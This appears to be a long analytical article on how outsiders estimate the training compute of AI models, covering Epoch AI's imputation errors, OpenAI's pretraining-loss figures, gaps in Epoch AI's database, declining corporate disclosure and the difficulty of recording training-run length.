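Epoch AI's imputed figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, may be too low. It is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the project was "aiming for another 10x jump". tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* treats it as known that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 3.3 times the imputed figure for GPT-4.5.

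Tootoonchian was describing an aim, though, and he may not have meant ten times as many operations. AI researchers often speak of "effective" compute, which counts gains from better training methods as extra compute, so a tenfold increase could take far fewer than ten times the FLOP.

It would have been a mistake to assume that past growth in compute continued with GPT-5. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue this trend. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI published no figure for either model, so this comparison relies on outside judgements.

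Epoch AI's argument depends on the relative returns from pretraining and post-training (the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning). Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. It estimates that the new techniques would give equal performance with the same post-training budget and only $20 million of pretraining.

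OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had. It was under pressure from competitors, including Anthropic, whose models had been better at programming. Epoch AI's claim covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thought the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's research spending on compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

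The number of chips OpenAI had would also have cast doubt on the figure of 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 of them. The run would have used close to half of the company's chips for about three months, leaving too few for experiments and for answering users.

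The table sets out the cases. The labels are those in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Outside estimate (FLOP) | Method and label | Developer's statement | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores; Low-precision | Cost "a few $10M's" | Probably within a factor of 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10^26 | Mollick's sorting by generation; no label | Not a 10^26 FLOP model | Too high, by up to 9 times |
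| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Training cost; Low-precision | Cost a few tens of millions of dollars | Not testable |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores; Low-precision | "Aiming for another 10x jump" | Too low by 3.3 times, if OpenAI used ten times GPT-4's FLOP |
| Claude Opus 4.x | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's estimate from model size; no label | Most 2026 Claude models under 10^26 | Too high by at least 3 times, for models under the limit |
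| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Speculative | None | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | 10^27 | Past growth; no label | None | Unknown; Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 |

No developer in the table gave a number of operations, so the sizes of the errors are also estimates. For GPT-4.5, it is uncertain even whether the estimate was too high or too low.

### Do the errors lean one way?

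Imputation overstates the compute of models that are newer than the reference models, and the error grows quickly with the age gap. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the overestimate would be a factor of about 2.4 after six months and 36 after two years. Reference models from 2024 are therefore nearly useless for estimating the compute of a Claude model from 2026.

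IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic also trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he conceded that the company can't see their training data. If he is right, estimates for Claude based on other companies' models would be too high, even if those models were up to date.

Projecting past growth tends to give estimates that are too high if the estimator assumes that a leading model must also be among the largest. Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year describes the models with the most training compute, which are not always the best models. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

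Growth in a company's compute spending does not necessarily mean that its training runs have grown in proportion, because the money also pays for experiments, generating training data and answering customers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The final training run can be a very small part of such spending. A run costing $200 million, Epoch AI's illustrative figure for pretraining GPT-4.5, would be about 2% of that quarter's total.

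The evidence that outsiders generally overestimate is weaker than these arguments suggest. In Epoch AI's own test of imputation, five of the seven estimates were too high. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, at least five of seven would be too high 23% of the time. The seven estimates are also not independent, since four are for Llama 3 models.

Imputation can also underestimate compute when a developer uses it less efficiently than the reference models' developers did, which may have happened with GPT-4.5. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, may be another example. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet observers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, so imputation would give all three models similar compute. The method therefore understates the real differences between companies by overestimating the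 compute of efficient developers and underestimating that of inefficient ones.

Developers also choose which errors to correct. A company looks efficient when it announces that it used less compute than people thought, and it gains much less by announcing that it used more. Anthropic also had a policy reason for its disclosure. It wants governments to lower the compute threshold for regulating large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and the disclosure supports its case that the higher threshold misses capable models. The statement was not simply self-serving, because the lower threshold would bring more Claude models under regulation and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside. But public corrections are still likely to be mostly downward, whether the database more often overestimates or underestimates compute.

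Outsiders should lower their estimates for Claude models released in 2026. Scaling down every developer's figures by the same amount would be a mistake, because the main reason for the Claude errors may be particular to Anthropic.

### What OpenAI's loss figures can check

On 22 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, but no compute figures. He was proposing a measure on which companies could base shared limits. Kaplan's article was a reply and included the same kind of data for Claude.

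Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the usual convention, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

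More compute lowers the loss, but so do better training methods and data, and nobody outside the company can separate these effects well enough to convert a loss into FLOP. Losses can sometimes show which of two models from the same company used more pretraining compute. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, while GPT-4.5 reached a clearly lower loss of 0.876. GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-4.5, when OpenAI's methods were presumably at least as good, so its higher loss suggests that it used less pretraining compute.

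This is the best outside support for Epoch AI's judgement about GPT-5, but it concerns GPT-5.2, a later release. Pretraining loss also gives no information about post-training compute, which Epoch AI's claim covers too.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, and may have shared a pretrained base model. That would fit Epoch AI's similar compute figures for the two (3.6 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP), although Epoch AI used different methods to obtain them.

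Epoch AI's imputed training compute for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.8 times its figure for GPT-4. The extra compute, along with better methods from the 14 months between the two releases, should have lowered the loss noticeably. But GPT-4o's loss was 0.904, almost the same as GPT-4's, so the imputed figure may be too high.

Another possible explanation is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between the two models. thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it is. thezvi also notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a fairly small amount of text.

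These losses cannot be compared between companies, because OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code and Anthropic used different data. Claude 1, from 2023, has a loss of 0.313, less than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's, though it is a far weaker model.

Loss also misses the training done after pretraining, which outsiders find hardest to estimate. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 against GPT-4o's 127 on Anthropic's version of a capability index devised by Epoch AI. The difference came after pretraining, and the loss figures don't show how much compute it took. Loss doesn't track capability steadily either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since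 the start of 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities.

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The GPT-6 models do have a much lower loss than GPT-4.5, as one would expect if the prediction was right. But Pachocki attributes the fast progress of 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute investments together, and either could have lowered the loss, so only a compute figure from OpenAI could show whether Epoch AI was right.

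## What the public database leaves out

Most AI models have no estimate to compare with the developer's figure, because the record is blank. Epoch AI publishes how many models have an entry in each column of its database, which held 3,731 models on 27 November 2026.

| Field | Models with an entry | Share | What researchers can't do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% | Place the model on a growth trend or compare it with a legal threshold |
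| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% | Look up the peak speed that turns chip-hours into FLOP |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% | Tell a short run on many chips from a long run on few |
| Training time | 558 | 15% | Measure run length |
| Compute cost | 225 | 6% | Work out how much compute the developer got per dollar |
| Utilisation | 63 | 2% | Calculate compute from chip-hours without guessing how busy the chips were |

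Training compute has more entries than training time partly because Epoch AI can estimate compute in several ways but records training time only if someone reported it. Model size has more entries than either, with 64% coverage, because Epoch AI can often calculate it from a published description of the model's structure.

Fewer models are usable when a question needs several fields at once. A study of how developers trade off the number of chips against training time needs the type of chip, the number of chips and the training time for the same model. At most 558 models can have all three, and the true number is probably lower, because different models may be missing different fields. Epoch AI also gives power figures for 783 models, but it calculates them from the number of chips, so they add no new evidence about the training runs.

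Records of fine-tuned models are particularly incomplete. The database names the earlier model that the developer started from in 709 cases, but it gives the fine-tuning compute in only 260. So for at least 63% of these models, users of the database can't separate the compute used for fine-tuning from the compute used to train the earlier model.

These gaps have remained as the database has grown. Between Malik's March 2026 download and late November, it gained almost 500 models but only two utilisation values.

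### How a model gets into the database

Epoch AI has three conditions for including a model in its database. Reliable documents must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, it must learn from data, and someone must have trained it. These conditions are easy to meet, so the database's contents depend mostly on which models the staff find. They add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

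Coverage is best for language and vision models published since 2018. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from that period, compared with 131 and 152 from 2010 to 2018. It had only 215 models of any kind from before 2010, mostly ones that textbooks and reviews mention. Epoch AI says coverage is probably worse in specialised fields such as audio generation. It says coverage may also be worse for Chinese models, because its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents, but it thinks this matters little for the largest ones.

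Many studies use only the models that Epoch AI marks as notable, which were 1,128 of the 3,731 in its database in late November. A model needs to meet only one of six criteria to be marked notable, and each favours a different kind of model.

More than 5,000 citations are enough for a model to be included in the database. Citations take years to build up, so this criterion favours older models. It also favours models that came with a research paper over products that a company announced in a blog post. The database has a citation count for only 40% of its models.

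A model can also qualify as notable if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Training cost is closely tied to compute, the quantity researchers want to study, so notable models will tend to have used more compute than models in general. An expensive run by a secretive company can qualify this way only if outsiders can estimate its cost.

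A model can also qualify as notable by being the best available at a task when it came out, usually according to a recognised benchmark. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a peer-reviewed publication. Expensive training runs that produced mediocre models are therefore less likely to appear, and someone studying the relationship between compute and quality sees mostly successes. Chinese models met the notability criteria less often in the past, so Epoch AI dropped the requirement when it compared the growth of compute in China and elsewhere in early 2025.

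The criterion of one million monthly users favours consumer products. The remaining two criteria, historical significance and the discretion of Epoch AI's staff, require judgement. Staff can add, for example, a model that was unusually cheap for its performance. This partly corrects the tilt towards large models, but other researchers can't reproduce these choices by following a rule.

Epoch AI gives a study of how performance grows with compute in board games as an example of a paper it would leave out. The models were small, the paper was not highly cited, and the researchers did not try to beat any record. But such a study compares many models trained with different amounts of compute under otherwise similar conditions, so it is useful evidence of how extra compute affects performance.

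When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute. Its older *Epoch Database Guide* explains that staff excluded the smaller versions from statistical analysis so that one design would not count several times. That makes sense for a graph of growth over time, but researchers lose comparisons between models that the same team trained at about the same time, often on the same type of chip. The two smaller Salamandra models are one such pair. These comparisons are among the best available for studying how run length depends on model size, because differences between companies can't explain a difference within a family.

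### Definitions that change

The citation threshold for notable models rose from 1,000 in the old guide to 5,000 in the current documentation, but the Epoch AI page from which most people download the data still gives 1,000. A model with 3,000 citations therefore qualifies under one current page but not the other. Epoch AI's documentation changelog doesn't mention the change. Researchers who compare the number of notable models in downloads from different years could mistake a change in the rule for a change in the field.

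The term "frontier model" also has two definitions. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) and the main data page define it as a model among the top 10 by training compute when it was released. The current description of the database's columns defines it as one among the top 5, and 138 models are marked as frontier. The changelog records that Epoch AI "clarified" the criterion in May 2025, but not what it was before or after.

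The number of models counted at each date somewhat changes the estimated growth in training compute. In its comparison of China with the rest of the world, Epoch AI found that training compute outside China grew 4.8-fold a year when it used the ten largest models at each date, and 4.2-fold when it used only the largest one. Epoch AI considers the trends not very sensitive to this choice, but over three years the first rate gives 111-fold growth and the second 74-fold.

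Under either definition, a model can count as a frontier model only if the database has a figure for its training compute. If a company trains one of the five largest models but reveals too little for an estimate, the sixth-largest takes its place. In January 2025 the database had no compute figure for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so without imputed figures the frontier would have left out leading products of both OpenAI and Anthropic. For its comparison with China, Epoch AI imputed figures for 11 such models from their benchmark scores, and reported that adding them did not noticeably change the results.

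Epoch AI says it started that comparison with 2,361 models and had 2,233 left after dropping those without a publication date or a compute figure. The whole database now has only 1,429 models with a compute figure, so the description of this step is probably wrong. Anyone repeating the analysis would need to check the code, which Epoch AI has published.

### Why companies stopped reporting

OpenAI began disclosing less about its models with GPT-4. It published a long research paper on GPT-3 in 2020. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 was also long, but *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, points out that the report described what the model could do and left out its architecture and training compute. OpenAI has scattered the documentation of its later models across safety documents, launch announcements and product pages.

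The fullest evidence on what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have published since 2023. They check whether each company has disclosed 100 specific items about its main foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

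The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers rewrote most of the indicators for 2025, making many of them stricter, and kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, and these did badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney 14 each. Without the newcomers, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The 2024 scores were high partly because companies could publish new information in reports they wrote for the Index.

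There are signs of a real decline in disclosure. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project, 30% of the companies the centre contacted in 2025 submitted a report, down from 74% in 2024. The compute indicators changed less than the others, and some companies now disclose less under them. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that it used 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2025 it gave no figure for its new model, although it still had one of the three highest overall scores.

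The 2025 edition has nine indicators on compute. They cover the compute, duration and hardware of the final training run, the total compute including experiments, the company that supplied the compute, how the developer divides compute among its teams, energy use, carbon emissions and water use.

| Company and model | Compute indicators met, out of 9 | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | 9 | All nine |
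| DeepSeek (R1) | 4 | Duration, hardware, supplier, division among teams |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 2 | Supplier, carbon emissions |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6) | 2 | Supplier and one other |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) | 1 | Supplier only |
| Anthropic (Claude 4), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3) | 0 | None |

Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about compute beyond, at most, the supplier. The supplier is the easiest item to disclose, since companies such as Google and Amazon can name themselves. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used for the final training run. At most four companies disclosed how long that run took.

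Even these scores are generous. A company can get a point by explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming the party that does, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the chips used. It can generally also get one by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. A full score therefore doesn't prove that every number is public.

IBM and Writer have less to hide than the leading developers because their training runs are small. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer put the cost of its model at $7 to 8 million. Wan and colleagues observe that the models that used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, come from the developers that disclose the least. Compute fields are therefore blank more often for the largest training runs.

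Meta is a partial exception among large companies. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) describes it as the most transparent developer on training emissions because it publishes GPU-hours, chip type and carbon emissions for each Llama release. GPU-hours and chip type are enough for a decent hardware-based estimate of training compute, but not to work out how long the run took.

Companies rarely explain why they withhold a number. According to *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), developers may argue that limited transparency protects safety, security or privacy. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google have justified withholding information on security grounds. Security is a stronger reason to hide how a company guards its models than to hide the total number of operations, which would be of little use to someone trying to steal a model. Yet both companies disclosed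 enough about their protections against theft to earn the Index's point for them, and neither disclosed its compute.

Competition better explains why companies don't disclose compute. A rival that knows a model's training compute and test scores can judge how efficiently the company trains. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in compute may see it as a competitive advantage and deliberately withhold the figures. The companies did not give this reason themselves, but it is consistent with McCandlish's admission that Anthropic's disclosure had a competitive downside.

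Wan and colleagues also argue that industry-wide pressures can't be the whole explanation, because IBM met every indicator on the resources behind its model while Mistral and Midjourney met none. They conclude that much depends on each organisation's choices. IBM is weak evidence about the leading companies, though, because it sells mainly to businesses and isn't competing to train the largest model, so it gives up less by publishing its compute.

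Several companies gave reasons for not taking part in the Index. One did not consider itself an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. A third said its team was too busy to prepare a report, which involved collecting information from different teams and approving its release within four weeks, or up to six with an extension.

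### What researchers report in academic papers

Academic authors face more formal demands. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires every submission to include a completed checklist, according to its handbook (NeurIPS 2026). One question is whether the paper gives enough information about computing resources for others to reproduce each experiment. The accompanying guidelines, which *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reproduces in its appendix, ask for the type of chip, the compute for each run and an estimate of the total. They also ask authors to disclose whether the project used more compute than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments.

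These guidelines would produce excellent records if everyone followed them, but authors don't have to. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review, but answering "no" to a question on it is generally not a reason for rejection, according to the instructions in *Lost in the Request* (2026). Some authors answer "no" because they have no records. *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (2024) reports that its team worked loosely on the project for about ten months and didn't write the information down. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) used a local cluster that kept no logs, and says instead that a modern GPU could repeat the experiments in under 24 hours.

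Authors may also feel pressure to answer "yes". *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on an earlier NeurIPS checklist, found that for many questions, answering "yes" was associated with a higher acceptance rate, though better papers may have had more to report. Only 34% of respondents considered the answers useful for judging a submission, so reviewers probably do not check them closely.

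*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to measure how often papers report their hardware, searching 6,517 papers on foundation models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. About 17% gave the number of GPUs. The study puts the share naming the type of GPU at 24% in one passage and 17% in another, without explaining the difference. Hao and colleagues found that rates tended to be higher at conferences with reporting requirements. NeurIPS and ICML ask authors about compute directly, while ICLR and COLM leave it optional.

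These percentages include papers that had nothing to report because the researchers did not use GPUs. A survey by the same team avoids this problem by comparing first authors' answers about 312 papers with what the team could find in the text.

| Item | Papers whose authors supplied it when asked | Of these, papers in which the team found it | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 116 | 60% |
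| Type of GPU | 292 | 151 | 48% |
| GPU-hours | 281 | 32 | 89% |

The middle column depends on a correction to the published text. Hao and colleagues write that 172 papers contained the number of GPUs, 141 the type and 249 the hours. These are almost certainly the counts of papers that lacked the information, because otherwise they don't match the missing rates reported. The software may also have overlooked some figures that were in the papers.

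Papers left out time more often than any other item, and it is also the item most often missing from Epoch AI's database. Most of these authors could estimate it when asked, so its absence from a paper doesn't mean that nobody knew it. However, the authors were volunteers who each received a $20 gift card, and they may have kept better records than others.

A number in a paper can also be incomplete. For 140 papers, the team had GPU counts from both the text and the author. The two counts matched in 39% of cases, and in 46% the author reported more GPUs than the paper did. Some authors explained that the paper left out certain experiments, or that they had used several machines and described only the one that ran most of the experiments.

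Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found better coverage in 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. The share that named a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share that gave both the model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. Their software was tested against 400 hand-labelled papers, so these figures are more dependable than those from Hao and colleagues' search. The two studies also cover different papers, so their rates need not agree.

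Chen and colleagues found that, after controlling for year, conference and research topic, the type of organisation behind a paper added little to predictions of whether it reported its GPUs. This suggests the omissions were more habit than strategy, unlike the pattern among companies. The study could not test whether researchers who used more GPUs were less likely to report the number, because the test would need the numbers that papers left out.

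Better reporting at conferences would mostly improve the records of small runs. Among papers that reported enough to calculate it, the median combined peak speed of the hardware in 2025 was 1,248 trillion FLOP/s, equivalent to four A100s. Running nonstop at that speed for a year, the hardware would perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Companies that train models above the threshold can announce them without submitting a paper to a conference.

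## Why run length is hard to record

Few models in Epoch AI's database have a recorded training time, and those times don't all measure the same thing. Some developers count every day between the start and end of a run, including stoppages (elapsed time). Others count only the hours in which the chips were training (computing time). A figure can also be total chip-hours divided by the number of chips, which is the time the run would have taken if every chip had worked without a break (nominal time). Any of these can cover pretraining alone or all the training that went into the released model.

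Researchers need computing time to estimate compute with the hardware method, because stopped chips do no useful work. They need elapsed time to study how long developers will wait for a model.

Epoch AI defines training time as the time that passes during training, so ten GPUs working for one hour count as one hour. It includes every phase of training, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but leaves out the training of any previously published model that the developer started from. The definition doesn't specify whether to count a week engineers spent replacing broken machines, or the days between phases. The field is meant for reported times, but the 95 days entered for GPT-4 come from second-hand reports.

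### The Llama 2 record

Even the example entry in Epoch AI's database, which should be among the clearest, gives a run length that may be two days off. It lists Llama 2 70B at 1,000 chips and 1,728 hours, or 72 days, but the published total of 1,720,320 chip-hours is exactly 1,024 chips running for 1,680 hours, or 70 days.

Rounding can explain the difference. Dividing 1,720,320 chip-hours by 1,000 chips gives 1,720 hours, or 71.7 days, which rounds up to 72 days, or 1,728 hours. The two run lengths differ by less than 3%, too little to affect any trend.

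An error in the number of chips would matter much more. On 2,048 chips, for example, the same chip-hours would last only 35 days.

The chip-hours also cover only pretraining, but the 1,728 hours are entered in a field meant for the elapsed time of all phases. If Epoch AI calculated that figure from the chip-hours, as the arithmetic suggests, it leaves out fine-tuning and any stoppages that Meta didn't include in the chip-hours.

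### What the logs show

The gap between elapsed and computing time is easiest to see in Meta's 114-page logbook for OPT-175B, written by the engineers who kept the run going. Lockwood's *opt 175b*, a page of technical notes, dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 calendar days. Susan Zhang, who worked on the model, has given its length as 56 days. Lockwood had not searched the logbook for an explanation of the seven-day difference.

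The computing time follows from the number of operations and the speed of the chips:

4.30 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ (992 chips × 147 × 10^12 FLOP/s) = 2.95 × 10^6 seconds, or 34 days

Zhang and colleagues reported 147 trillion FLOP/s as their highest speed, so the chips probably worked for somewhat longer than the 34 days this speed implies. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on a later family of models, also assumed 34 days when it compared the two projects' carbon emissions. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, puts the loss to failures at 56% of the total time, measured against an ideal run, which would leave only 25 to 28 days of useful work.

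| What is counted for OPT-175B | Days |
|---|---|
| First day to last day on the calendar | 63 |
| Zhang's account | 56 |
| Computing time, from operations and chip speed | 34 |
| Entry in Epoch AI's database | 33 |
| Ideal time, if failures took 56% of the total | 25 to 28 |

Epoch AI's 33 days is a reasonable figure for computing time. By its own definition, the entry should probably be 56 or 63.

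Much of the lost time went on repairs. At least 35 times, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and restarted manually from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimated more than 70 automatic restarts as well, because they had replaced many more machines than the manual restarts could account for. They also experimented during the run. At one point they switched to a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, then switched back when progress stalled.

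Larger clusters break down more often because they have more chips. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the research collaboration BigScience trained on 384 GPUs, had one or two GPU failures a week, according to the same survey. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 480 GPUs, describes hardware problems almost every week. Meta's 419 unplanned interruptions to Llama 3 405B in 54 days come to about 54 a week on 16,384 GPUs, or 1.3 a week for every 384 GPUs, which is close to BLOOM's rate. The comparison is loose because Meta's count includes software and network faults.

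Training runs with similar failure rates can lose very different amounts of time. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training for Llama 3, compared with 52 to 59% for OPT by Lockwood's calculation. Meta's automation improved a great deal between the two runs, and Llama 3 needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days. So researchers can't use a standard factor to convert computing time into elapsed time.

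Those 54 days cover only the part of Llama 3's pretraining that Meta chose to analyse, so a table that lists them as the run length would be wrong. Epoch AI records 89 days for the model, but that figure doesn't correspond to a single number of chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists one configuration with 8,192 GPUs and others with 16,384. If all 16,384 had run for 89 days at the reported 400 trillion FLOP/s each, they would have performed 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third more than Meta's stated budget of 3.8 × 10^25. Stoppages totalling 10% of the time would explain less than half of the excess. Meta probably used fewer chips for part of the run, which a database with one field for chips and one for time cannot record.

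Academic projects often have to share their machines, which adds another kind of delay. *Salamandra Technical Report* describes work that began on a cluster before it opened to users. After it opened, every new job had to wait in a queue until enough machines were free. The report's figure of about 215 days for its 40-billion-parameter model is a forecast made while the model was still training, and it doesn't include time spent in the queue.

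*Apertus* (2025), the report on a fully open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, gives a training time that could be mistakenly entered in a database as the length of the actual run. It states that a 70-billion-parameter model can realistically be trained in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. This describes what the team could do once its system was working well. The actual run used between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs over several months and took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures, downtime or early performance problems. That total would take 61 days on 4,096 GPUs or 122 days on 2,048.

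The Apertus training run was split across many supercomputer jobs. The computing centre limited each job to 48 hours, so every job queued its successor soon after it had started properly. A job log would show a long chain of short runs, and only the team could say where the training run began and ended.

Even a good record of the final training run can cover only a minority of a project's computing. The team behind *BLOOM* (2022) estimated that the final run produced about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing, with the rest coming from intermediate runs, evaluation and similar work. Epoch AI lists BLOOM's run length as 117 days. If emissions were roughly proportional to chip-hours, the other work used about 1.7 times as many chip-hours as that 117-day run.

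### Ten months of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, has the longest run in Epoch AI's list. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Epoch AI records its length as 296 days, the time between those dates. But Berner and colleagues also state that the system trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions.

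Epoch AI recorded elapsed time for OpenAI Five (296 days) but computing time for OPT-175B (33 days), so OpenAI Five's run appears nine times as long. It was 4.7 times as long in elapsed time and 5.3 times as long in computing time.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI Five was one run. The team kept changing the model and the parts of the game it could handle, and the game's publisher released new versions. Starting again each time would have cost too much, so the team transferred the trained parameters into a modified model that played equally well and continued training. It did this more than twenty times in ten months and called the process surgery. A stricter definition of a run could split OpenAI Five into twenty or more.

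Afterwards, the team trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun needed about a fifth of the compute and eventually beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. Berner and colleagues give its training time as two months, but they also date it from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is 25 days, and don't explain the difference. Whichever is right, much of the length of OpenAI Five's run came from developing the system while it trained, and a field for training time can't separate development from training.

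### Where a run ends when training continues

Language-model developers now face the same problem, because reinforcement learning can continue for as long as the model keeps improving. The most detailed public account is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. It reports the elapsed time for the 32-billion-parameter model because the team thought the usual single dollar figure gave a poor picture of what training takes.

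Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, counting from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. Pretraining took 47 of those days. The team used half the cluster for the first 9.5 days and all of it for the next 35. Two shorter pretraining stages took the remaining 2.5 days.

A run's nominal time can be far from its real one. In the first 44.5 days, the model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Each GPU processed 1,960 tokens a second when training was going well, and at that speed 1,024 GPUs would have finished in 32 days. The half-sized start accounts for almost five of the extra days, and crashes and slowdowns for most of the rest.

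Post-training took another nine days, and it is harder to identify a single run there. The team didn't know the best settings, so it trained four versions side by side for 36 hours with different learning rates (how strongly each training step changes the model), then spent about 12 hours testing and merging. The next stage needed only about 18 hours of training, but cluster faults stretched it over several days. Reinforcement learning took about five days, and the team lost at least one of them to instability. The lengths of all these runs add up to more than the nine days that passed.

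After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The new model's training time depends on whether the count includes the training done before the first release.

| What is counted for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Days |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 47 |
| Everything up to the first release | 56 |
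| Everything, without the gap between the two periods of training | 77 |
| Only the training after the first release | 21 |

Epoch AI's rule about published base models could justify the last figure, because Olmo 3 Think was already public when the extra training began. If the team had kept that model private for three more weeks, the same work would have counted as 77 days. Similarly, when a company builds several products on one pretrained model, the recorded time would depend on whether it had published that model first.

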